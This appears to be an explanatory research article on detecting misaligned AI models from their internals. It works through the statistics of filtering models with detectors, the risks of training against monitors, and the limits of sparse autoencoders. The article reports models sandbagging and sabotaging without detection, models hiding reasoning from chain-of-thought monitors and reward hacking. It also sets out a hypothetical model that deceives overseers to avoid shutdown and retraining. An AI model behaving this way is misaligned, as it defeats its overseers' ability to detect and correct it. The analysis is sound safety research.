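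They also did not test reinforcement learning, where models learn from rewards and an agent might learn to get them by cheating. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes proposals for detecting such cheating from a model's internals, including an index that treats extreme outliers in the activations as an early sign. Some researchers also train the model against such readings. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), for example, tries this with activation probes. After such training, a clean reading could mean either that the model does not cheat or that it has learned to evade the probes.

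### What Anthropic and OpenAI inspect

Anthropic has published the more detailed accounts of internal inspection. For Claude Opus 4.6, it used sparse-dictionary features, activation oracles, comparisons between versions of the model, and *attribution graphs*, which trace how features lead to an output. It also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and repeated its behavioural tests, to see whether the model would act differently if it did not suspect a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic also looked for sandbagging in transcripts from two partly trained snapshots and the final model.

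Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview came closer to inspecting a model during training. It trained a sparse dictionary on a snapshot from *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a third-party summary of the system card, lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the dictionary's labelled features. According to *Section 4b* of the same summary, Anthropic used such features to monitor a sample of post-training transcripts.

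Some of these inspections produced unwelcome results. One commentator reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's representation of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased more sharply than in any earlier model. Anthropic apparently called this moderately concerning but still released the model in April 2026. Anthropic also deployed Fable 5, although the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports signs in the model's internals that it knew some of its actions were transgressive while taking them.

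Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* for the reasoning. The *Risk Report* argues that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, on the training these particular models received, and on its alignment assessment. The report also covers monitoring during training and a review before Anthropic's own staff start using a model. Evidence from model internals is therefore at most one part of the argument.

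The rating had previously been "very low". In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it had raised the rating because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the models' behaviour prompted the change.

OpenAI relies more on what its models write. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block GPT-6 Astra before anyone in the company used it. It also describes monitoring everything the model did, including its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview does not mention inspecting activations.

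A chain of thought is an output, and a model can learn to control it. OpenAI found that Astra does this better than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security rules overall, so it may have been flagged less often because it behaved better. But a monitor that reads only the chain of thought could not distinguish better behaviour from better concealment. OpenAI concludes that the field needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

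OpenAI has stopped training over safety concerns, though in response to its agents' behaviour. It says in *Path to Astra* that it paused certain frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements, and restarted the largest paused run on 28 August.

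There seems to be no public case of a developer discarding a model based solely on evidence from its internals, although a company could do so without announcing it. The closest report, about a much smaller matter, is in The Bleeding Edge's newsletter *LLM Weekly — W19* (2026), which claims that Anthropic found and fixed a bug in a paid product after translating Claude's activations into readable descriptions.

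## What discarding failed models does to the odds of alignment

When developers discard every model that fails a detector, how much more likely the remaining models are to be aligned depends on the base rate (the share of models that were aligned before filtering) and on how often the detector passes aligned and misaligned models. Tests on models with deliberately planted misalignment provide little evidence about these rates for misalignment that arises naturally, so arguments about filtering mostly use invented numbers.

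### The odds after a pass

Let $A$ mean that a model is aligned, $M$ that it is misaligned, and $T$ that it passes the detector. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, is

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(M\mid T)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(M)}\times\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid M)}.$$

The left side is the odds that a passing model is aligned. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test, where $P(A)$ is the base rate of aligned models and $P(M)=1-P(A)$. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the chance that an aligned model passes divided by the chance that a misaligned model passes.

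*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on which detectors to use in training, repeats a 2025 example from Matt MacDermott. A developer has a list of training ideas, and a random idea from the list has a 90 per cent chance of producing a misaligned model. A detector passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. The odds of alignment are 1 to 9 before the test and the likelihood ratio of a pass is 9, so the odds after a pass are 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. In 100 runs, the developer can expect nine aligned models and nine misaligned ones to pass.

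The chance that any one run passes is

$$P(T)=0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=0.18,$$

so developers need $1/0.18$, or about 5.6, runs on average for each model that passes. The models they discard are nearly all misaligned. Only 1 in 82 is aligned, so a developer who runs out of patience and deploys a flagged model does much worse than one who never tested at all.

The 50 per cent figure holds however many models the developer discarded first, as long as the runs are independent. If $p=P(T)$, the probability that the first pass comes on run $n$ and is an aligned model is $(1-p)^{n-1}P(A)P(T\mid A)$. Summing over $n$ gives $P(A)P(T\mid A)/p$, which equals $P(A\mid T)$.

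MacDermott also considers a much worse case, with a base rate of 1 per cent and a likelihood ratio of 2. The filter hardly matters here, because it only raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99. A passing model then has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. The number of training runs needed to get a passing model depends on the pass rates themselves and not just their ratio. If the detector passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 45 per cent of misaligned ones, developers need about two runs. If it passes 20 and 10 per cent, they need about ten, and the passing model is no more likely to be aligned.

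A developer who wants 99 per cent confidence that a model which passes the test is aligned needs a likelihood ratio of 891 if 10 per cent of models are aligned before screening, and 9,801 if 1 per cent are. No test on a few dozen models with planted behaviours could establish either ratio. A detector that caught all 56 AuditBench models might still pass 5 per cent of misaligned models. If it also passed 90 per cent of aligned models, its likelihood ratio would be 18, enough to raise the share of aligned models from 10 per cent before screening to 67 per cent among those that pass.

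### Adding a second detector

Suppose the developer in MacDermott's example adds a second detector with the same error rates and keeps only models that pass both. If the two detectors err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. The odds that a kept model is aligned become $\frac{1}{9}\times9\times9=9$, or 90 per cent, and the developer needs about 11 training runs on average to get one model that passes. A third such detector would raise the probability of alignment to nearly 99 per cent, at about 14 runs. Several mediocre detectors with independent errors can therefore filter as well as one excellent detector.

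Independence is a strong assumption. Let $c$ be the chance that a misaligned model that has fooled the first detector also fools the second. $c$ is 0.1 if the detectors err independently on misaligned models, but it could be much higher if both rely on the same clue. The table assumes that the detectors still err independently on aligned models.

| $c$ | Passing models that are aligned | Runs per pass |
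|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 11.1 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 7.9 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 6.2 |

At 0.9, the second detector uses resources without improving the odds that a remaining model is aligned. Above 0.9, it lowers those odds, because it removes a larger share of the aligned models than of the remaining misaligned ones.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about safety techniques in general. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is one in ten, which is worse than using a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the rest.

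A small group of misaligned models that every detector misses limits how much stacking detectors can help. If 2 per cent of misaligned models pass every detector, then even perfect performance on all other models leaves the odds of alignment at 0.1 to 0.018, a probability of about 85 per cent. Adding more detectors that miss the same models cannot raise it.

### Training ideas that fail together

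MacDermott's calculation assumes the runs are independent, but the ideas on a developer's list may well succeed or fail together. They come from researchers who read each other's work and produce similar networks from similar data. Their success may also depend on how hard alignment is, with most of them working if it is easy and none if it is hard.

In the extreme version, there is a 10 per cent chance that every idea works and a 90 per cent chance that none does. The base rate is still 10 per cent, and a model that passes on the first run is still aligned with probability 50 per cent. But every failure is now evidence that the developer is in the hard world. If the first pass comes on run $n$, the odds of alignment are

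$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{0.1^{\,n-1}\times0.9}{0.9^{\,n-1}\times0.1}=\left(\frac{1}{9}\right)^{n-1}.$$

A model that passes on the second run has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, and one that passes on the third has about a 1 per cent chance. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes gets an aligned model 10 per cent of the time, as often as without a detector, because in the hard world a misaligned model always passes eventually.

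The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a fifth of the ideas work and a 50 per cent chance that none do. Retrying until a model passes then gives an aligned model about 35 per cent of the time. Developers who keep getting failures should therefore lower their estimate of the share of ideas that work, and at some point stop retrying and look for a different approach.

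Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, to judge which techniques would fail together. In their analysis, training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and *weak-to-strong generalisation* (having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model) share almost all their weaknesses. All three are vulnerable, for example, if strong tendencies towards deception emerge early in training. Six of the seven techniques depend on models generalising safely from their alignment training, which is what fails in goal misgeneralisation. The analysis rests on reasoning rather than experiment, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. Still, a developer who responded to a failed model by switching from human to AI feedback would have little reason to treat the next run as an independent attempt.

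### Discarding models and training on the detector

Instead of discarding flagged models, developers could add the detector to the *loss*, the quantity that gradient descent reduces:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{base}}(\theta)+\lambda D(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L_{\text{base}}$ is its error on the base objective, $D$ is the detector's misalignment score, and $\lambda$ sets how much that score counts. Discarding failed models can look like a milder form of training against the detector's score, because both select for models that pass.

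MacDermott argues that training against a detector is very different from discarding the models that fail it. In his example, every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour, with only slightly different weights, that is equally misaligned but passes. If gradient descent can lower the detector's score $D$ by changing only what the detector reads and not the model's goal, training could turn all the detectable failures into undetectable ones. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 1, and the chance of alignment would stay at 10 per cent. When developers only discard models, the score never affects any weights, so it doesn't matter how close the passing neighbours are.

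The figure for discarding follows from the assumptions, but the figure for training is a guess about the path gradient descent would take. Experiments give some reason to worry about training against a detector. Researchers have found that it can produce models that still misbehave but are no longer caught, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that such training can also affect what a monitor outside the training process can see.

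### What happens to the share of undetectable models

Discarding has a cost of its own. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* divides possible models into aligned ones, misaligned ones that the monitor detects, and misaligned ones that it does not. Call their probabilities $a$, $w$ and $s$, which add up to 1. If a filter removes all the detectable failures and does nothing else, the chance of an undetectable one becomes

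$$\frac{s}{a+s},$$

which is higher than $s$ whenever there was anything to remove. In a version of MacDermott's example with no false alarms, $a$ is 0.10, $w$ is 0.81 and $s$ is 0.09. Filtering raises the aligned share from 10 to 53 per cent, but it also raises the undetectable share from 9 to 47 per cent. A reader of the post noted that restarting training after each detection acts as exactly this kind of filter, provided the runs are independent.

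How bad this is depends on what the developer would have done without the filter. A developer who would have deployed the detectable failures under close monitoring has swapped many manageable problems for fewer, worse ones. A developer who would have deployed nothing now faces a new risk, a 47 per cent chance of undetected misalignment, which is clearly unacceptable for a dangerous system.

Training against the monitor could do better than the filter if it also turns some would-be failures into aligned models. Let $R$ be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned to undetectable models. If no detectable failures remain, the undetectable share after training is $s/(s+Ra)$. This is no higher than $s$ when $s+Ra\ge1$, and since $1=a+w+s$, the condition is

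$$R\ge1+\frac{w}{a}.$$

In the example, $R$ must be at least 9.1. If 90 per cent of models were aligned and only 5 per cent were detectable failures, an $R$ of 1.06 would be enough. So the more often different training runs set off the monitor, the more cautious developers should be about training against it. This is counterintuitive because more flagged examples also give developers more data to train on. According to the post, training against the monitor may still be reasonable if all the examples come from a single checkpoint.

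Nobody knows how to measure $R$ reliably. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests building several monitors whose errors seem unrelated, training against some and testing with the others. One reader doubted that enough such monitors exist, and thought companies would have an incentive to claim success whatever the result.

### When training on the detector could be better

A reply to MacDermott's argument points out that training on a detector changes the base rate as well as the detector's accuracy. Call training with the detector in the loss method 1, and training without it method 2. After discarding the models that fail, method 1 gives better odds of alignment if

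$$\frac{P(A\mid1)/P(M\mid1)}{P(A\mid2)/P(M\mid2)}\times\frac{P(T\mid A,1)/P(T\mid M,1)}{P(T\mid A,2)/P(T\mid M,2)}>1.$$

The first fraction is how much training on the detector improves the odds before the test. The second is how much of the detector's likelihood ratio remains after that training. In MacDermott's example, method 2 gives a passing model even odds of being aligned. If training on the detector reduces its likelihood ratio from 9 to 3, method 1 wins if it raises the base rate of aligned models above 25 per cent. If the detector becomes completely useless, the base rate must exceed 50 per cent. Method 1 may also be much cheaper, because developers never have to repeat a run if the detector passes every model.

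Training on a detector might greatly raise the base rate of aligned models if the detector is hard to fool early in training, even if it becomes easy to fool later. Early pressure could push the model towards an aligned goal, which it might keep as it becomes more capable, although developers could learn nothing from the detector by the end. This requires goals to persist through the rest of training, which nobody has established. A badly chosen test could also reduce the base rate. For example, a test that rewards models for confessing few mistakes might penalise honest models more than dishonest ones.

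The two formulas measure different things, so their results can conflict. With $R$ at 5, training in the earlier example would make 85 per cent of models aligned, compared with 53 per cent from filtering. But the other 15 per cent would be undetectably misaligned, up from 9 per cent without training or filtering. Someone choosing between the two would prefer training, though someone who could safely contain the detectable failures might prefer neither.

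### Recent defences of using internals in training

Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) argues that researchers should at least find out how well using internals in training works. All alignment training optimises some stand-in for the behaviour that developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept outputs as a stand-in but rule out internals. Internals might even be better for some purposes, such as checking whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. He also argues that a training signal doesn't have to be unbeatable. Gradient descent tends to find whatever is easiest to learn, so if good behaviour is nearly as easy to learn as bad behaviour, a fairly fragile signal could be enough to make the model learn the good behaviour instead.

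Critics replied that developers might then have no untouched detector left for a final check. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, and that making one unreliable may not affect the others. He worries more about repeatedly refitting a probe during training than about training against a fixed probe, which developers could probably replace with a newly trained one afterwards. He also doubts that developers have much to lose yet, because he does not trust any existing lie detector. That distrust weakens the case for the filter as much as it weakens the case against training on internals.

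*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a narrower defence. Byrnes agrees that the obvious way of training language models with interpretability in the loop is almost certainly a very bad idea. He defends it for a system closer to his picture of the human brain, with separate parts for beliefs and desires. The detector reads the beliefs, but the reward it influences updates only the desires, so no gradient directly pushes the beliefs to become unreadable. He later added the correction that if the system happens to do something bad that the detector misses, the reward can still reinforce it. Language models do not separate beliefs from desires in this way, and it is not clear how to make them do so while keeping their performance competitive.

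*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a middle position. It cites several experiments in which training against strong or varied detectors produced honest models, particularly when the detectors caught most of the bad behaviour and training kept the model close to an honest starting point. It recommends training against some detectors and reserving others that fail in different ways for evaluation. One proposed test is to train models with planted behaviours against one detection method and measure how much worse the other methods become.

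### Paying for retries

An average of 5.6 runs may be affordable for a small model, but at a hypothetical 10 billion dollars per run, they would cost 56 billion. In MacDermott's example, a developer who can afford only three runs has a 55 per cent chance that no model passes, or 75 per cent with two independent detectors. If the developer then deploys the last failed model anyway, the overall chance of deploying an aligned one is 23 per cent with one detector. The odds calculated for a filter hold only if the developer is prepared to deploy nothing when every model fails.

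Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a cheaper plan. Developers start from one pretrained model and audit it with many methods while they fine-tune it. When they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back only as far as necessary, and try again with a changed procedure. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale with Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions showed the model cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic adjusted the fine-tuning, which partly fixed the problem. These retries share a pretrained model, so they are less independent than full runs and can't remove a problem that pretraining caused.

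After discarding a failed model, researchers use the detectors' results to decide what to try next, so the detectors influence which models get trained. Anthropic acknowledges that each round applies a little selection pressure against the detectors. It thinks developers with a full set of excellent and varied detectors could plausibly go through thousands of rounds without seriously weakening them, but with only two or three detectors, a handful of rounds could be enough to select a dangerous model that passes.

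Developers can't tell from the pass rate alone whether their changes have made more models aligned or let more misaligned models pass. Suppose several rounds of changes double the pass rate in MacDermott's example from 18 to 36 per cent. The share of all models that are aligned may have risen to 32.5 per cent, in which case 81 per cent of passing models are aligned. Or that share may still be 10 per cent while the share of misaligned models that pass has risen to 30 per cent, in which case only 25 per cent of passing models are aligned. A new detector with the original error rates and independent errors would help to distinguish the two cases, because it would pass 75 per cent of the selected models in the first and 30 per cent in the second. Anthropic likewise recommends introducing new detectors late if many rounds are needed.

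Even a company that intends to keep a detector out of training can find it difficult. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training a model's written reasoning to "look nice", because monitors depend on that reasoning. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed this reasoning to the training signal. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A detector that reads activations could leak into training through similar mistakes.

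### Filtering early checkpoints and small runs

Discarding bad models early saves most of the cost. Suppose developers apply MacDermott's detector after the first tenth of training and complete only the runs that pass. The expected cost per completed model is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.18}+0.9\approx1.5$$

full runs instead of 5.6. The saving is real only if the detector works as well on the unfinished model, and if the model's goal doesn't change later. If a fifth of the aligned models that pass become misaligned in the rest of training, and none of the misaligned ones improve, 40 per cent of the completed models are aligned. A second, independent detector of the same quality at the end would raise this to 86 per cent, at a cost of about 3.5 full runs. Applying both detectors to finished models would give 90 per cent, but at a cost of 11.

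Small runs can also help developers choose between training ideas, which may be a better use of a good detector than filtering random attempts. Suppose that one idea in ten always produces aligned models and the other nine never do. Testing each idea in three small runs would take 30 runs. If the detector's errors were independent from run to run, an idea that passed all three times would have 81 to 1 odds of being the good one, or a probability of nearly 99 per cent. If a bad idea always produced the same kind of misalignment, and the detector either caught that kind every time or never, three passes would give no more evidence than one, and the odds would be even. An idea that works in a small model may also fail in a large one, so developers would still have to inspect the large model.

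## What an inspection can miss

A misaligned model can pass even a careful inspection. The inspectors' tools may describe only part of what the network computes. The model may not yet have the goal or plan that will make it dangerous. Or it may expect the inspection and avoid showing what the inspectors are looking for.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Researchers call the extra network in sparse dictionary learning a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. Its encoder turns a model's activations $a$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

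$$z=\sigma(W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d z+b_d$$

The matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is a *latent*, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one feature they can name. Training makes $\hat a$ as close to $a$ as possible on average. An SAE can therefore omit a rare or faint pattern with almost no increase in its average error, even if that pattern determines what the model does in some unusual situation.

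In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated whether SAEs help to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's language models (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*). They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets. The new prompts included unfamiliar *jailbreaks* (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a toxic sentence in capitals.

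An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could even fit the training prompts. Probes that combined several latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental regularities.

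They also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations $\hat a$ to see how much information the SAE had lost. The table shows how far these probes fell short of probes on the original activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

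With the original SAE, the shortfall was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar test prompts. A developer who checked this SAE only on familiar prompts would have thought it preserved nearly everything relevant. The original SAE was trained on general text, and the extra training on conversations closed about half of the gap between probes that used latents and ordinary probes. What an SAE captures therefore depends on its training data as well as on the model.

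The comparison with linear probes is weaker evidence against the filter than it seems. A linear probe needs labelled examples of its target, and developers have none for a goal that nobody has thought of. The SAE also revealed a flaw in the researchers' data. One latent responded to question marks, and only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A commenter added that the model may have its own concept that is similar but not identical to "harmful intent". Knowing that concept could help to predict the model's behaviour even if it matched the human labels less well. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict when the model will refuse a request. That test would be closer to what the filter has to do.

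Other comparisons were also disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. The Google DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept using SAEs to explore models and data.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

Two SAEs can also give quite different lists of features for the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched its partner's. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared only 30 per cent of them, while two for the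 much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42 per cent.

The researchers then trained nine SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the latent paired with it in another SAE responded to fragments of longer words, often in languages other than English.

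Overlap was higher with an older type of SAE and with longer training, but lower with larger dictionaries. An unmatched latent doesn't prove that the other SAE lost the information, because that SAE may have divided up the same activations differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

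*Enumerative safety* is the hope that inspectors could check every feature in a model and confirm that none is dangerous. That would require a complete list of features, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes one look harder to get. On artificial data with known features, SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the features while accounting for 71 per cent of the variation in the data. On real activations, SAEs with partly random features were as interpretable as fully trained ones. So neither accurate reconstruction nor readable latents show that an inspector has found every feature.

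Even a complete list of a model's features would be hard to judge, because a feature that responds to guns could belong to a model that plans violence or to one that recognises guns in photographs. A correct description may also stop applying when the inputs change, as it did for a quarter of the sign-matching heads in the bracket networks.

Some researchers never expected a complete list. One commenter on the Google DeepMind results sees SAEs as a sophisticated way to group activations, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough and incomplete interpretability should be useful already.

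### The price of a guarantee over all inputs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured what it costs to leave nothing out. They trained 151 tiny Transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs $t$. For each network $M$, the researchers wanted to prove a statement of the form

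$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t,M(t))\big]\ge b,$$

where $f$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $b$ is therefore a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

The networks turned out to work in a simple way. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that gets the most. Gross and colleagues used different amounts of this explanation in their proofs:

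| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's main parts to reduce the number of cases | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix those numbers. The proof that takes the least compute replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations and assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible value.

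These worst-case assumptions add up. Each approximation may be nearly exact, but unless researchers understand why the errors don't reinforce one another, they have to assume they do. One crude version of the type of proof that takes the least computation to check guaranteed only 0.0003 per cent accuracy. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small, in which case the problem would probably get worse in deeper networks.

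A guarantee about average accuracy also can't rule out misbehaviour on a rare trigger. A minimum of 95.3 per cent still allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers, and a network that failed on a single chosen input would have almost perfect accuracy. Developers would instead need a guarantee about the worst input and a formal definition of misbehaviour. Deception has no agreed formal definition, unlike a task such as "output the largest number". Testing every input is impossible for a language model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ prompts of just ten tokens.

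*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later groups that worked on compact proofs, and presents the method as a way to grade explanations. A more accurate explanation allows a higher guaranteed minimum, and a simpler one allows a shorter proof. Grading explanations is useful to researchers, but it falls far short of certifying a model as safe. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. That might make the method workable for larger models, but it would no longer rule out rare bad behaviour.

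### Goals and plans that do not exist yet

Understanding the whole network would still not be enough if the danger depends on something the model has yet to learn. Hubinger's *More variations on pseudo alignment* discusses *suboptimality deceptive alignment*, in which a model with a misaligned goal is not deceptive only because it lacks some piece of information. A hypothetical model that runs a company's computers, and wants them to stay switched on, shows how this could happen:

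1. In training, following the operators' instructions always keeps the computers on. The model follows them and has nothing to hide.
2. Inspectors test the model for deception. They find no plan to mislead anyone, because there isn't one, and approve it.
3. After deployment, the model reads that the operators will soon switch off some of the computers and retrain any model that objects. It now has a reason to look cooperative while it tries to prevent this.

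The model had a lasting goal from the start, and it has now read in the new document that people might change that goal. If it also expects the threat of retraining to end, it meets Hubinger and colleagues' conditions for deceptive alignment. Its weights may not have changed, so a developer who compared them with the inspected copy might find no difference.

The inspectors in step 2 correctly found that the model wasn't deceptive, but they also needed to know *why* it wasn't. A model that cares only about its current task should never want to become deceptive, whatever it learns, but one that merely lacks a fact could become deceptive whenever it learns that fact. Inspectors could distinguish the two by reading the model's goal, or by giving it facts it might be missing and inspecting it again, though the second method requires guessing which facts matter.

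Hubinger also raises the possibility that even if ordinary inputs are unlikely to make the model deceptive, an adversary, such as a competing AI system, could deliberately supply one that does. Developers might then discover the problem only after competing systems had become widespread. Because copies of a model have the same weights, one piece of news could make many of them deceptive at once. *Deceptive alignment* warns of a cascade in which many systems defect together, perhaps during a war or natural disaster.

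A model can also have a dangerous goal but no plan for pursuing it. Hubinger has compared such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which doesn't need to work out what it would do in a jungle. The model may have learned that pleasing its overseers is a good way to gain influence, and would start planning only when an opportunity came up. Some of the planning could also happen outside the network. If an AI agent follows instructions in a file, its internals may show only that it follows them, so inspectors would have to read the file too.

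### Models that expect an inspection

The gaps described so far could let a misaligned model through by accident. A model might also exploit them if passing would help it pursue its goal, it knows roughly what inspectors look for, and it can influence what they find. In that case, the most capable misaligned models may be the most likely to pass, and tests on weaker models would overestimate how well the detector works.

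A model could plausibly learn about inspections from its training text, which includes interpretability research, and Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell tests from real use. It is much less clear that a model could control its own activations well enough to hide something from inspectors. GPT-6 Astra has some control over its written reasoning, but a model could not easily find out whether an attempt to hide something in its activations had worked unless developers trained it against the detector. Inspectors can also copy the model, run it as often as they like, and use tools that did not exist when it was trained.

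Because of these advantages, many people expect a model's internals to be harder to fake than its behaviour. Partly for this reason, Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now calls the argument an "isolated demand for rigor", because people who make it hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability does not meet either.

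Nobody knows how much the inspectors' advantages would help against a model far more intelligent than they are. In the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader compared the contest to a chess game in which the stronger side starts without its queen. A large enough handicap lets a weak player win, but it is hard to say in advance how large it has to be. One chess program trained to play without its queen reportedly still plays at a rating of 2,000 to 2,700, depending on the time limits, a range from strong amateur to leading grandmaster. Another reader objected that a chess program cannot change the rules, while a superintelligent system might find a way to.

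### A dispute over priorities

In 2023, a critic of the field rejected nearly all of the arguments in Nanda's list of reasons to do interpretability. The critic thought developers could probably get whatever they want from interpretability more easily without it. For example, if a company announced that it had found deception in a language model, the critic thought it would most likely have done so by prompting the model. The critic also argued that interpretability researchers had mostly explained phenomena that others had already found, and had not helped to predict new ones.

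The claim about prediction was reasonable when it was made but is weaker now. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that "@@" would disrupt line breaks, which is a small counterexample. Predicting a model's goals would be much harder.

The critic also thought that interpretability could do harm by giving developers a false sense of control or helping them build more capable models, and that it was attracting too many new researchers. On one AI safety course in 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were about interpretability. The critic preferred to keep models reasoning in ordinary language that people can read, and gave a 60 per cent chance that dangerous plans would have to pass through such reasoning. The researcher who had proposed this hypothesis gave it 20 per cent.

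One respondent argued that nobody can list the uses of a scientific breakthrough in advance. Demanding practical applications from early research on electricity, for example, would have stopped it too soon. The respondent also argued that developers can only make neural networks safe by design if they understand what happens inside them, but agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the field.

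A Google DeepMind researcher gave a more specific defence of interpretability, listing uses that don't require a complete account of the network. AI systems in a debate could use it to criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Testers could use it to find the consideration a model's decision depends on, then build a case that changes that consideration. It could also help explain accidents. The same researcher wanted more work on practical tasks, because people who misunderstand a model will fail at them.

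### Nanda's case for several imperfect methods

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) accepts much of this criticism but still recommends using interpretability. Nanda doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing can provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He cites errors in current tools and a "long tail" of untidy rules and half-learned habits in language models. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner part of the network, but he cannot be sure. It is also very hard to prove that a network contains no mechanism for deception.

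Nanda therefore wants developers to combine methods that fail for different reasons. Some methods use only what the model reads and writes. Developers can monitor its written reasoning, edit that reasoning so that the model concludes it is not in a test, or ask many copies the same question and look for inconsistencies. Interpretability could add evidence that these methods miss and help make them more effective. He thinks this would be valuable even if it only worked on systems less capable than superintelligence, because those systems could already be very dangerous. He would probably not put interpretability first, since monitoring written reasoning looks easier.

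One reader replied that monitoring written reasoning may stop working if future models do more of their reasoning in their internal activations. Interpretability tools would then matter more, but there would also be more internal reasoning to interpret.

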